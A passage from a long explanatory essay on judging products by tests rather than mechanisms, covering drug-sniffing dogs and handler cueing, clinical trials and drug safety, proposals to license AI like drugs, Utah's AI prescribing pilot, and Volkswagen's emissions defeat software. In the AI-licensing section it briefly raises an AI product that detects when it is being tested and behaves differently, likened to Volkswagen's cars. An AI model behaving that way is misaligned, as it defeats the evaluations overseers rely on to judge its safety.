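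Alerts to lingering smells are harder to classify. Kagan wrote that a dog "recognizes an odor, not a drug", so an alert to an old smell is a correct response. That is a fair way to grade a dog, but probable cause depends on what a search is likely to find. She added that a well-trained dog's alert still makes it fairly probable that drugs or other evidence of a drug crime are present. That probability depends on how many people carry the smell without the drugs, which certification tests do not measure. Lawful products can also trigger alerts. Dogs that detect cocaine respond to methyl benzoate, a chemical by-product that also occurs in perfume. When dogs at one school singled out two pupils, the search found only a bottle of perfume.

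Police can reply that they seldom use dogs on random cars. An officer usually calls for a sniff after noticing something, such as Harris's shaking, and drivers who arouse suspicion are presumably more likely to be carrying drugs. In Phipps's example, where a dog detects 95 per cent of drugs and has a 6 per cent false-alarm rate, raising the base rate from 2 to 10 per cent raises the probability that an alert is correct from 24 to 64 per cent. This is a good reply if the dog's signal is independent of the officer's suspicion.

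### What the handler expects

Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011), in *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, tested whether a handler's expectations influence the results of a dog's search. They recruited 18 teams of dogs and handlers who searched for drugs, explosives or both. All the teams were certified, and they searched four rooms of a church that none of them had visited before (UC Davis Health, 2011). The researchers told the handlers that each room might contain up to three target scents, and that red paper would mark the spot in two of the rooms. But no room contained a target scent. One room had only paper, one had only hidden sausages and tennis balls as bait for the dogs, one had paper marking the bait, and one had neither paper nor bait.

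Each team searched every room twice, for a total of 144 searches. The handlers called 225 alerts, all of them false, and only 21 searches produced no alerts, according to AviationPros. The total number of alerts did not differ significantly between rooms, but their positions did. Alerts clustered at the red paper, with more there than at the sausages and tennis balls.

The clustering is the best evidence in the experiment. The total of 225 alerts is harder to interpret. The researchers had led the handlers to expect drugs or explosives in every room, including the one without paper or bait, so nobody can say how many of the alerts would have happened without that expectation.

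Ensminger and Papet (2011) criticize the experiment further in *Cueing and Probable Cause*. Each morning an experimenter carried bags of real marijuana and gunpowder into the rooms and briefly set them down, to persuade the handlers that the searches were genuine. The bags could have left a smell, and because every room had contained them, there was no clean room for comparison. Lit's team answered that no dog alerted near the doors where the bags had stood. Traces of scent also cannot easily explain why alerts clustered around the paper.

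Ensminger and Papet's stronger objection is that the deception went beyond what happens at most traffic stops, where an officer has only a hunch. They compare it to telling a handler that a suspect has just left a pound of marijuana in a particular car. They also point out that the researchers did not film the searches. A handler may have prompted the dog to alert by moving or pausing, or may have reported an alert when the dog gave none, and without film nobody can tell which.

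A drug-detection dog may be responding to its handler rather than to a smell, much as Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany, seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to tiny movements by the people watching. A handler may also report an alert that the dog did not give, and a court can guard against this without knowing how a dog's nose works. In a Nebraska case from 2000, a trooper said that his dog had alerted by sniffing more intensely, a sign so subtle that perhaps only someone who knew the dog would notice it. The dog had been trained to scratch. The judge looked on the video for a signal that anybody could observe, found none, and excluded the evidence.

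DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020), in *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*, ran a follow-up without deception. Twenty professional teams and 39 amateur ones searched three areas, the last of which was empty. Half the handlers knew that two scents were hidden in total and that one area had none. The others knew only that there were three areas to search. False alerts were about equally common in both groups, which suggests that ordinary uncertainty does less harm than a false tip. However, the professional groups had only ten teams each, and a survey afterwards found no difference between the two groups' expectations. More troublingly, 40 per cent of the professional teams called a false alert in the empty area, although nobody had told them it contained a scent.

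If a handler's hunch can influence the alert, a court that starts from the hunch and then adds the alert counts some of the same evidence twice. In the extreme case, a dog that alerts whenever its handler is suspicious is equally likely to alert to guilty and innocent suspects. The factor in Bayes' theorem then drops from 18 to just 1, and the alert adds nothing. In one Arizona case, a dog alerted almost every time police used it, which a deputy attributed to lingering smells. The trial judge could not see why police needed a dog that almost always alerted.

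### From the test to the street

The best recent evidence on whether controlled tests predict real performance comes from explosives dogs. In *Explosive detection canines in the field*, Karpinsky, Browning and colleagues (2025) put 56 working teams through a demanding American certification test and a set of more realistic searches. Teams that did well on one generally did well on the other, which supports the Supreme Court's faith in controlled tests. But none of the 54 teams that completed at least a full day met the standard, which requires a 90 per cent detection rate with under 10 per cent false alerts. The best team had a detection rate of 88 per cent, with 6 per cent false alerts.

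Other certification tests are less strict, and they vary even within a single agency. A court that presumes a dog reliable because it has a certificate may therefore be relying on a hard test or an easy one. Small changes in test conditions can also affect results. At one site the organisers taped parcels shut, which many handlers said they did not do in training. Teams found one of the explosives in only 5 per cent of attempts on the first day, but in 67 per cent by the second.

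A dog's results also depend on its handler. In *You Are Not My Handler!* (2018), nine dogs worked with two handlers. They detected significantly less with the second, and three of them did not work for that handler at all. Handlers interviewed for *Insights from the field* made the same point by contrasting a dog with a gun, which fires the same way whoever holds it. Aldo had earned his lapsed certificate in 2004, before he began working with Wheetley. At the roadside, he was working with Wheetley and sniffing a door handle that Harris touched every day. In the only tests of Aldo and Wheetley together, Wheetley often knew where the drugs were.

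The Australian state of New South Wales has published the kind of data the Florida court wanted to see. The state's Ombudsman, an independent watchdog, followed 17 dogs over two years and reported in 2006 that police had found drugs after 26 per cent of 10,211 alerts. All the dogs were Labradors with similar training, but their individual rates ranged from 7 to 56 per cent. The average has barely changed since. Police found no drugs in nearly 71,000 of the more than 94,000 searches that followed an alert between 2013 and mid-2023, according to AAP's *Bad smell for drug-detection dogs at music festivals*.

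The police told AAP that most searches either found drugs or led the person to admit recent contact with them. Cate Faehrmann, the Greens politician who obtained the figures, replied that people make such admissions under duress. The earlier report also gives reason to doubt the police's claim. About 60 per cent of those found without drugs admitted some past contact with cannabis, but the police knew of no scientific evidence that dogs would alert to somebody who had only been near others smoking it.

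The dogs do seem to provide some information. NSW Parliament's *4984* (2026), a written answer from the police minister, reports that officers found drugs in 217 of the 355 strip searches that followed a dog's signal in 2024, or 61 per cent. The rate for other strip searches that year was about 37 per cent. Officers strip-search only a small share of the people that dogs single out, so some of the difference may come from officers' choices about whom to search.

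### Dogs and predictive software

Michael Rich and other legal scholars have compared drug dogs with software that predicts who is likely to be committing a crime. The arithmetic is similar. A program that flags 5 per cent of innocent people will produce mostly false alarms where the crime is rare, however well it did in the vendor's tests. Its misses will also go unrecorded, because police search the people it flags. If officers decide whom to check, their suspicions affect the results, as a dog handler's may.

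The comparison between dogs and software is weaker on what the signal means and how a court can test it. A dog responds to a smell present at that moment, whereas a program may rely on old arrest records, which partly reflect where police chose to look. Engineers can store every prediction, run the program again on the same data and change one input at a time, but nobody can replay Aldo's sniff at the door handle. Courts also have reliability rules for machine evidence. If a program's owner could have kept complete records at almost no cost, courts would have little reason to give the program the benefit of the doubt that *Harris* gives a dog.

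## Medicines: approval by clinical trial when the mechanism is unknown

Medicines agencies rely on controlled tests in place of an explanation, as a judge does when accepting a drug dog's certificate. But clinical trials can involve thousands of people, companies must run them before selling the product, and the agency examines the results itself.

The US system of approving drugs by clinical trial dates from the thalidomide disaster, which mostly happened in other countries. Under a 1938 law, a company had to show the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, and could start selling it if the agency did not object by a deadline. From 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Oldham Kelsey, repeatedly objected to thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in West Germany, because she thought the safety evidence was too weak. In late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked the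 drug to severe limb deformities in babies whose mothers had taken it while pregnant. It harmed about 10,000 children worldwide.

Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962. Companies now had to wait for FDA approval before selling a drug, and had to prove that it was effective as well as safe. The law requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, which it defines as "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations" by qualified experts. It does not require companies to show how the drug works. If the mechanism is unknown, FDA labelling rules require the label to say so.

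The FDA approved lithium for mania in 1970, and the label still describes the way it stabilises mood as unknown, though researchers have proposed several mechanisms. The Australian psychiatrist John Cade discovered its effect in the 1940s while testing a mistaken theory that a toxin in patients' urine caused their illness. Psychiatrists prescribe lithium because patients in controlled trials did better on it than on placebo.

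The FDA also applied the new standard to drugs that had reached the market between 1938 and 1962. By 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, although doctors had prescribed them for decades.

### From the laboratory to approval

Companies test a drug on animals first and then on people, in phases. The FDA gives these typical sizes:

| Phase | People | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Find a safe dose |
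| 2 | Up to several hundred | Look for signs of benefit and for side effects |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Measure benefit and find the commoner side effects |
| 4 | Several thousand | Study the drug after approval |

The agency roughly estimates that 70 per cent of drugs pass phase 1, a third of those pass phase 2, and 25 to 30 per cent of the remainder pass phase 3, which leaves about six in every hundred. Almost all the drugs tested entered human trials because scientists had some reason, usually a mechanism, to expect a benefit. Mechanisms help scientists choose which drugs to test but, judging by these pass rates, are a poor guide to which will work.

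### Why randomisation can stand in for mechanism

Suppose a hospital gives a new heart drug to some patients and not to others, and fewer of the treated patients die. The drug may have saved them, or the doctors may have chosen patients who were already likely to survive. The difference in death rates between the two groups is the sum of two parts:

observed difference = effect of the drug on those who took it + difference that would have existed anyway

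To separate the two without randomisation, an investigator would have to know everything else that affects survival, such as age, kidney function and smoking, and adjust for it. That requires much knowledge about the disease, and a cause nobody has thought of will still distort the answer.

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the drug, as if by coin toss. The assignment does not depend on a patient's age, kidney function or undiscovered genes, so the difference between the groups due to causes other than the drug is zero on average. In any one trial it will differ from zero by chance, but statisticians can calculate how large this difference is likely to be, and it tends to shrink as the trial grows. Investigators therefore do not need to know what the other causes are.

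Randomisation does not prevent bias that arises after patients are assigned to a treatment. Patients may feel better because they know they are taking the drug, and doctors who know may judge those patients' progress more favourably. Blinding guards against this by hiding from both patients and doctors who is taking the drug and who the placebo.

A trial's result is an average for the people in it. Angus Deaton and Nancy Cartwright, an economist and a philosopher, argued in 2018 that a trial does not by itself show that a treatment will work for anyone else. Companies often exclude pregnant women and people with several illnesses from trials, though these people may later take the drug. To apply the result to their patients, doctors assume that human bodies are broadly alike and use what they know about, for example, how failing kidneys clear a drug. They therefore rely on some knowledge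 of mechanism even when nobody can explain the drug's main effect.

### When the mechanism pointed the wrong way

In the 1980s, cardiologists had a persuasive explanation for why some heart attack survivors died suddenly. Survivors whose hearts produced frequent extra beats were more likely to die, and an extra beat can set off a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping. The FDA had approved two drugs that suppressed extra beats, encainide and flecainide, for treating abnormal rhythms. Many doctors prescribed such drugs to survivors who had no symptoms, expecting that fewer extra beats would mean fewer deaths.

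The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute tested this in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began enrolling patients in 1987. All the patients had suffered a heart attack within the previous two years and averaged at least six extra heartbeats an hour. Each patient first took one of the trial drugs openly, and only those whose extra beats largely disappeared were randomly assigned to either the drug that had worked for them or a matching placebo.

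The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial in April 1989. After an average of ten months, the final count for those two drugs was:

| | Patients | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 755 | 63 | 8.3% |
| Placebo | 743 | 26 | 3.5% |

If the drugs had made no difference, each of the 89 deaths would have been about equally likely to occur in either group. The chance of 63 or more occurring in the drug group would then have been roughly one in ten thousand. Because this calculation requires no theory of heart rhythm, the investigators could conclude that the drugs were killing people before anyone could explain how.

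The trial was a particularly severe test of mechanistic reasoning because it randomised only patients whose extra heartbeats the drugs had already suppressed. Extra beats did predict death, and the drugs did suppress them, as the reasoning assumed. But the extra beats may have been mainly a sign of a damaged heart, in which case suppressing them would not repair the damage. The drugs could also provoke fatal rhythms themselves.

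Doctors would not have noticed this from treating their own patients. A doctor with 20 such patients on the drugs would have seen one or two die in ten months, compared with about one without the drugs, and one or two deaths would have been unremarkable after a heart attack. Some doctors had thought it unethical to give heart patients a placebo, but the patients on placebo were safer.

A surrogate endpoint is a result that regulators measure in place of the one patients care about, such as extra heartbeats in place of survival. Regulators still use surrogates. Since 1992 the FDA has been able to grant accelerated approval to drugs for serious diseases based on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict benefit, provided the company later confirms the benefit. In 2021 it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab this way because the drug cleared protein deposits from the brain, although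 the FDA's outside advisers had found the evidence of slower mental decline unconvincing. The maker, Biogen, abandoned the drug in 2024.

### The rule of three

Trials are much better at showing benefits than at finding rare harms. If *n* patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the true rate may still be above zero, and a short calculation shows how high it could plausibly be.

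Let *p* be the true rate. The chance that *n* patients in a row escape the side effect is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and

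*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If none of the n patients in a trial has a particular side effect, the 95 per cent upper bound on its rate is about 3/n, which doctors call the rule of three. After a trial of 3,000 patients with no cases, the side effect could still affect one person in 1,000. A harm that affects one person in 1,500 has about a 13 per cent chance of not appearing in a trial of that size. If ten million people then take the drug, it will injure more than 6,000 of them.

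Many drugs reach the market after being tested in fewer patients than that. For long-term medicines for conditions that are not life-threatening, international guidelines ask for about 1,500 people to be treated in total, at least 100 of them for a year. A harm that appears in none of the 1,500 could still affect one in 500 patients, and a long-term harm that appears in none of the 100 could still affect 3 per cent.

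The calculation also assumes that anyone who sees the side effect will recognise it. Severe limb deformities were so rare before thalidomide that a few alert doctors could link them to a drug. A heart attack in a 65-year-old does not stand out, and the rule of three does not help detect harms that are already common.

### Rofecoxib and harms that look ordinary

Rofecoxib, which the drug company Merck sold as Vioxx, came out of research into how aspirin works. Aspirin had been on sale for more than 70 years when the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 that it blocks the production of prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation. Researchers later found that two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2, make prostaglandins. COX-1 also protects the stomach lining, while COX-2 is active mainly in inflamed tissue. A drug that blocked only COX-2 should therefore relieve pain with fewer ulcers.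 The FDA approved rofecoxib in 1999 with safety data from about 5,000 patients, which showed no sign of extra heart attacks.

The prediction about ulcers proved correct. In a trial of 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis, published in 2000, rofecoxib caused about half as many serious stomach problems as naproxen, an older painkiller. But the rofecoxib group had 17 heart attacks and the naproxen group had four. Editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which published the trial, later complained that the article had left out three more heart attacks in the rofecoxib group.

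Merck suggested that naproxen had protected the heart. Because the trial had no placebo group, its randomised comparison showed that the two drugs differed, but not which one was responsible.

Merck found that rofecoxib raised the risk of heart attack and stroke while testing whether it prevented growths in the bowel. It had given 2,586 people either the drug or a placebo. Forty-six of those on rofecoxib had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, against 26 on placebo. Adjusted for time in the trial, that was 1.50 events per 100 patients a year against 0.78. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after more than five years on the market. David Graham, a scientist at the FDA, and his colleagues estimated in 2005 that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

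This harm was not rare, affecting about one extra patient in 140 each year, but it was hard to detect because so many people have heart attacks anyway. A standard approximation for the number of patients needed in each group is 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*², where *p* is the average of the two rates and *d* is the difference between them. For these rates, it gives about 3,500 patients in each group, followed for a full year. The bowel trial collected just over 3,000 patient-years in each group. Most of the trials before approval were far shorter, and their patients had a low risk of heart disease.

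Around the time of approval, Garrett FitzGerald's group at the University of Pennsylvania found that drugs of this type reduced the body's production of prostacyclin, which discourages blood clots, but not its production of a related substance that encourages them. A plausible mechanism is not proof, as the heart rhythm drugs show, but this one was enough of a warning to justify a large trial focused on the heart, and nobody ran one in time.

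### Watching a drug after approval

Regulators monitor drugs in use and find some of the harms that trials miss. Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme, through which doctors report suspected side effects, in 1964 in response to thalidomide. The FDA has a similar database, to which companies must send the reports they receive. Reports work well for unusual injuries that appear soon after treatment but badly for common illnesses, because few doctors think to report a heart attack as a side effect and the reports don't show how many people took the drug without harm.

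Insurance claims and medical records can supply data on the missing patients. The FDA's Sentinel system lets its scientists compare illness among people who took a drug and similar people who did not. But doctors chose who got the drug, so the two groups may differ in ways that randomisation would have balanced, and analysts must again adjust for whatever they know about the disease. In 2007, after rofecoxib was withdrawn, Congress gave the agency the power to require further studies and label changes for drugs already on sale.

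### Mechanism as evidence again

Some diseases are too rare for a trial of useful size. In 2025 a baby known as KJ received a gene-editing treatment designed for him alone. He had CPS1 deficiency, an inherited condition that stops the liver from clearing ammonia from the blood. BioSpace's *New FDA draft guidance doubles down on expediting approvals* reports that the FDA's leaders at the time, Marty Makary and Vinay Prasad, used his case that November to propose a "plausible mechanism pathway".

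In draft guidance published on 23 February 2026, the FDA said it wants developers to identify the abnormality that causes the disease and show that the therapy acts on it or on a biological process close to it. Developers must also have good records of what happens to untreated patients, and confirm that the therapy reached its target or made the intended edit. For full approval, patients should improve, either in their health or in a biomarker, such as a blood measurement, already established as a predictor of benefit.

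Evidence about mechanism therefore supplements evidence about patients but does not replace it. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances A "Plausible Mechanism" Framework For Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the FDA's draft framework creates no new legal standard, despite the word "pathway". It describes how developers can meet the existing requirement of substantial evidence.

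Records of untreated patients take the place of a placebo group. If every untreated child with a disease dies by the age of two, a treated child who is healthy at five is strong evidence that the treatment works, even without a randomized trial. Such comparisons are much weaker if the disease progresses slowly and unevenly. This weakness was at issue in a dispute over uniQure's gene therapy for Huntington's disease. The company had compared its patients with outside records, but Makary and Prasad wanted a new trial in which some patients would undergo sham surgery. According to BioSpace's *Mikhail, Davis on board with regulatory framework tailored to rare disease therapies*, their successors decided the existing data were enough for a review, and uniQure applied for approval in September 2026.

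The heart rhythm trial is an obvious objection to this approach. The best reply is that the extra beats only accompanied the danger, whereas a faulty gene that produces a disease on its own is the cause. This reply works well for KJ's treatment but less well for therapies that target a step further downstream from the cause, which Arnold & Porter note the draft accepts if the rationale is clear. Knowing the cause also does not reveal side effects. If ten patients receive a therapy and none is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 26 per cent, by the exact form of the rule of three.

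In these documents, understanding a mechanism also allows evidence from one product to support another. A gene editor consists of a part that makes the change and a guide that takes it to the right place in the DNA, so developers can alter the guide to treat a different mutation in the same gene. The FDA's *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026), another draft dated 27 October, would have companies define in advance how far their product may vary. According to Akin's *FDA Focuses On Individualized Gene Therapy Development* (2026), a company could usually add new versions within those limits using laboratory data alone. The agency expects clinical data if scientists do not understand how the laboratory results relate to what happens in patients.

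Both documents are still non-binding drafts. In BioSpace's *Busy FDA gives rare disease sector complementary pathways, unanswered questions*, the lawyer Eva Temkin calls the framework a "very narrow construct" and says it is unclear what companies would have to do after approval. That gap is important because so few patients will have taken the product by then.

The FDA used to expect two successful trials, but in February 2026 Makary and Prasad announced that one trial with confirmatory evidence would be the default, including for common diseases. At the usual statistical threshold, a useless drug has about a one in 40 chance of passing one trial and a one in 1,600 chance of passing two. If one in ten of the drugs tested works, and a trial detects nine in ten of those, then by Bayes' theorem a drug that passes one trial has an 80 per cent chance of working, and a drug that passes two has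 a 99 per cent chance. The confirmatory evidence has to make up the difference, and draft guidance from 2023 allows it to include evidence about mechanism.

### Licensing AI like a drug

Drug regulation appeals to people who want to control AI because it shows that a government can require evidence about a product without requiring an explanation of how it works. The lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed an "FDA for algorithms" in 2017. In May 2023 the psychologist Gary Marcus asked the US Senate for an FDA-like safety review before companies release AI systems widely, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the same hearing that a new agency should license the most capable models. *Safe before sale* (2023), written by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, developed the idea in more detail. Tran's *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) used medicines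 as a model for overseeing opaque AI because drug regulators "did not require full causal clarity" and relied on trials, phased approval, disclosure, monitoring and compensation.

Tran describes these procedures accurately but treats each as a source of trust on its own, although most of them depend on the trial. Phased approval works because each phase yields a measurement that justifies the next, and disclosure is useful because there is a result to disclose. An AI regulator could copy all of these procedures and still lack a test that predicts how a system will behave in use.

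Trials predict how drugs will behave partly because the product stays the same. A tablet sold in ten years will contain the molecule that the trial patients took. But AI developers can update a model after the test, and even an unchanged model behaves differently when someone gives it new instructions or connects it to email and a bank account. A regulator would have to decide whether each of these changes creates a new product.

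Trial patients also resemble later users, though imperfectly, as the excluded groups show. A drug meets a limited range of conditions in the body, whereas people can type anything into a general-purpose AI model. Some people will deliberately search for requests that make the model do harm, but nobody looks for the patients a drug would hurt most in order to give it to them.

A patient's body does not respond well to a drug during a trial and then differently afterwards, the way Volkswagen's cars ran cleanly during emissions tests and polluted more on the road. Placebos and blinding deal with patients' expectations, but there is no equivalent for a product that detects when it is being tested.

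Drug trials also rely on patients' outcomes being largely independent. A trial of 3,000 patients is close to 3,000 separate experiments, and a side effect in one patient does not spread to others. Copies of an AI model share the same flaws, so a single fault can appear everywhere on the same day and may harm people who never used the product. *An FDA for AI?* (2024), by the FDA historian Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, raises this and other difficulties, including that the product is hard to define and nobody can yet list the possible harms. It concludes that drug-style approval, applied simply, would fit frontier AI badly, though better testing methods could improve the fit.

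AI has the advantage of scale, because testers can run a model a million times at little cost. If none of those runs failed, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the failure rate at three in a million, but only for the kinds of input they tried.

### Medical AI that changes

These objections are much weaker when an AI system does one defined job for a defined group of patients. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes and gives a result without a specialist. The evidence was a study of 900 patients at ten ordinary clinics, in which the program found 87 per cent of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90 per cent of the rest. The agency did not need to know how the program recognised a damaged retina, because experts could check each answer independently.

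The developers stopped changing the program before the study, so the product on sale matched the one they had tested. Developers of other systems want to retrain them on new data, but the older rules required a new application for a significant change. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a plan for changes along with the device. Under guidance finalised in 2024, the plan describes the intended changes, explains how the company will develop and test each one, and assesses the risks. The company can then make those changes without applying again, but must apply for any others.

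As under the draft rules for gene editors, the regulator approves a range of products instead of one. But developers of gene editors can sometimes explain why a new version should behave like the old one. Retraining can improve a neural network on average but make it worse for some group of patients, and nobody can rule that out by inspecting the change. The developer has to test each new version on data that was not used to develop it, with enough people from each group.

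### The acne pilot in Utah

Utah is testing AI prescribing in a way closer to the phases of a drug trial. On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health, a New York company, began offering acne prescriptions written by AI, and Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports three stages of physician review. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes the process. Patients scan their faces with an app and enter their medical history, and the program chooses among eight creams and gels. During the first stage, which covers 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it. The program then prescribes for another 400 people without waiting for approval, and a physician reviews its decisions every week. After that, a physician checks at least 10 per cent once a month.

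Utah has limited the risks. According to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*, only adults with mild to moderate acne can take part, and those excluded include people who are pregnant or have weakened immunity. Nolla must report any harm to the state within 24 hours. Its chief executive, Luis Wenus, argues that the side effects of creams are mostly redness, dryness or peeling, which is a sensible reason to start with creams.

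The numbers are small, however. A program that made a dangerous mistake in 2 per cent of cases would have a 13 per cent chance of getting through the first 100 patients without one. Even after 500 cases without a serious error, the true rate of such errors could plausibly be one in 167. Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company had already tested more than 10,000 cases. No serious errors in that many would be far more reassuring, provided the test cases resembled the photographs patients take at home.

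The bigger difference from a drug trial is that the reported terms include no comparison group of similar patients whom doctors treat in the usual way. Nolla must report how often its program agrees with the reviewing doctors, but this measures whether the program imitates them, and a doctor who sees the program's choice first may be inclined to accept it. The company also reports the outcomes it observes, but acne often improves or worsens by itself. Utah officials could randomly assign some applicants to an ordinary online consultation, then have assessors who don't know which patients the program treated compare everyone's skin after three months.

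Officials have described the scheme as an experiment, and its origins are partly political. An earlier pilot let the company Doctronic use AI to renew existing prescriptions. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern, and the Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). HealthDay reports that the state kept the Doctronic programme but removed two drugs from its list. Nolla met the board before starting, and the board chose the physician who oversees the reviews. Fox 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that the state has also recruited outside evaluators for its medical AI pilots.

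Utah relies on a 2024 state law that lets officials agree not to enforce certain requirements against a company while it tests a service, as Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains. The Utah Department of Commerce said of a similar pilot that such an agreement is not an endorsement or approval of the technology. A patient who receives the cream may not realize this, particularly since each prescription carries the name of a clinician who did not write it.

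## Diesel engines: a test that the product could recognise

By the 1990s a diesel engine, unlike a drug, could behave differently when it was being tested. A computer controlled the fuel supply, and could distinguish an official emissions test from a motorway journey by its readings of speed, temperature and time. Two groups of manufacturers used computers to do this, nearly twenty years apart. Both cases involved nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that help to form smog and can trigger asthma attacks.

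### The test on rollers

To check a new car model's emissions, a technician drives one of the cars on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays still. The technician follows a fixed pattern of speeds called a test cycle. The main American cycle, the FTP-75, imitates a city trip with frequent stops. It lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles at an average of 21 miles per hour. Instruments measure the exhaust, and the regulator compares the result with a limit per mile. For the Volkswagen cars involved in the later scandal, the limit was 0.07 grams of NOx per mile, or about three-quarters of a gram for the whole trip.

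The test cycle is public and always the same, so laboratories can compare results and no manufacturer can complain that its car faced a harder test. But as Contag, Li and colleagues point out in *How They Did It* (2017), a manufacturer that knows the exact test conditions can also program a car to behave differently under them.

The limit is a performance standard, so manufacturers choose how to meet it. They can feed some of the exhaust back into the engine, but this produces more soot, which clogs the filter that catches it. They can trap the NOx in a catalyst, but the engine must burn extra fuel every few minutes to clear it. They can also inject urea into the exhaust, but then somebody has to refill the urea tank. A car that runs cleanly only during the test is therefore cheaper or more pleasant to own than one that always does.

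US law anticipated this by banning defeat devices, defined as devices that make emissions controls less effective in conditions a driver can reasonably expect to meet. The law allows exceptions, for example to protect the engine from damage. In the early 1990s, technicians ran the emissions test with the air conditioning off. General Motors programmed its Cadillacs to burn a richer fuel mixture whenever the air conditioning was on, which stopped the engine from stalling but raised carbon monoxide above the limit. The company settled with the government for $45 million in 1995.

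Having the air conditioning off is a crude sign of a test, because many drivers leave it off. But the manufacturer loses little if the software mistakes an ordinary trip for a test, since the car just runs cleanly for a while, and much more if the software fails to recognise a real test.

### Truck engines in the 1990s

The official test for heavy diesel engines lasted 20 minutes and imitated stop-and-go city driving, according to Truckinginfo's *Engine Manufacturers to Pay $83.4 Million in EPA Fines*. Long-distance trucks mostly travel at a steady speed. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said manufacturers had programmed engines since as early as 1988 to switch to a fuel-saving mode on the highway, where they emitted up to three times the NOx limit. The Justice Department's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement With Diesel Engine Industry* (1998) reports 1.3 million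 such engines, from seven companies with 95 per cent of the US market. In 1998 alone they emitted an extra 1.3 million tons of NOx, as much as 65 million cars would.

The EPA found the problem in 1997, after one company's engine failed its test and the company had to let the agency examine it. EPA engineers tested the engine more rigorously than usual, and around the same time the agency began measuring trucks on the road with portable devices. Margo Oge, who ran the EPA's vehicle emissions office, told Transport Topics in *'EPA Betrayed Us'* that the software responded to timing, speed and temperature. Her staff learned from other manufacturers that the practice was common.

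In October 1998 the companies agreed to spend more than $1 billion, most of it on cleaner engines and $83.4 million of it on a civil penalty. They denied cheating, arguing that the EPA had set the test and had known for years how the electronic controls worked. They said they had settled because they could not sell engines without the agency's annual certificates. Oge replied that none of them had ever disclosed the software, although the rules required it. The case never went to trial, so no court decided who was right. The companies had a point about the test, which left out the driving that trucks do most, but the ban on defeat devices existed to cover the conditions that a test leaves out.

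After the settlement, the companies had to pass supplementary tests designed to expose defeat devices. US regulators later required emissions checks of heavy trucks in use, but in 2014 no US rule required anyone to check a car's emissions on the road.

### What Volkswagen's software did

In 2006 Volkswagen was designing a diesel engine for the American market. According to the BBC's *VW papers shed light on emissions scandal*, supervisors realised that the engine could not both meet the strict emissions limits due the following year and perform as customers wanted, so they asked engineers for software that would get it through the test.

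Contag's team worked out how the software operated by studying engine programs from Volkswagen's website for repair shops and technical documents that car enthusiasts trade online. Bosch, a parts supplier, had written the code, and Volkswagen had chosen the settings. The part that detected tests had a harmless-sounding name, the "acoustic condition".

When the driver started the engine, the program checked whether the coolant, fuel and oil were between −50 and 140°C and the air pressure was at least 795 hectopascals, which is normal at any altitude below about 2,000 metres. Almost every journey met these conditions, so the car usually started in its clean mode.

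The program then checked for signs that the car was not being tested. In the earliest versions, it left the clean mode after a set time or a set number of engine revolutions. From 2007, engineers added pairs of curves that gave the shortest and longest distance a car could have covered at each moment of a known test. If the car's distance fell outside one pair, the program ruled out that test. Once it had ruled out every test, up to seven in later versions, it switched to the road mode. For example, a car that joins a motorway and drives at 65 miles per hour covers 11 miles in about ten minutes, but the FTP-75 takes half an hour to cover the same distance.

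Some versions from December 2014 also checked the angle of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. By then California's regulator was already investigating Volkswagen.

The program could then change the timing and amount of fuel injected, and how much exhaust went back into the engine. Some models reportedly also injected less urea on the road. New York's attorney general alleged that Volkswagen's soot filter would last only 50,000 miles in normal use, not the required 120,000, which gave the company a reason to produce less soot and more NOx.

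### The university's road test

The EPA did not discover Volkswagen's software itself. Researchers in Europe had found that diesel cars emitted four to seven times the NOx limit on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a small non-profit, wanted to test diesels sold in the United States, where limits were tighter. It hoped to show European lawmakers that clean diesels were feasible (CAFEE timeline, 2019). CAFEE, the engine research centre at West Virginia University, won the contract and received about $69,000 (slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

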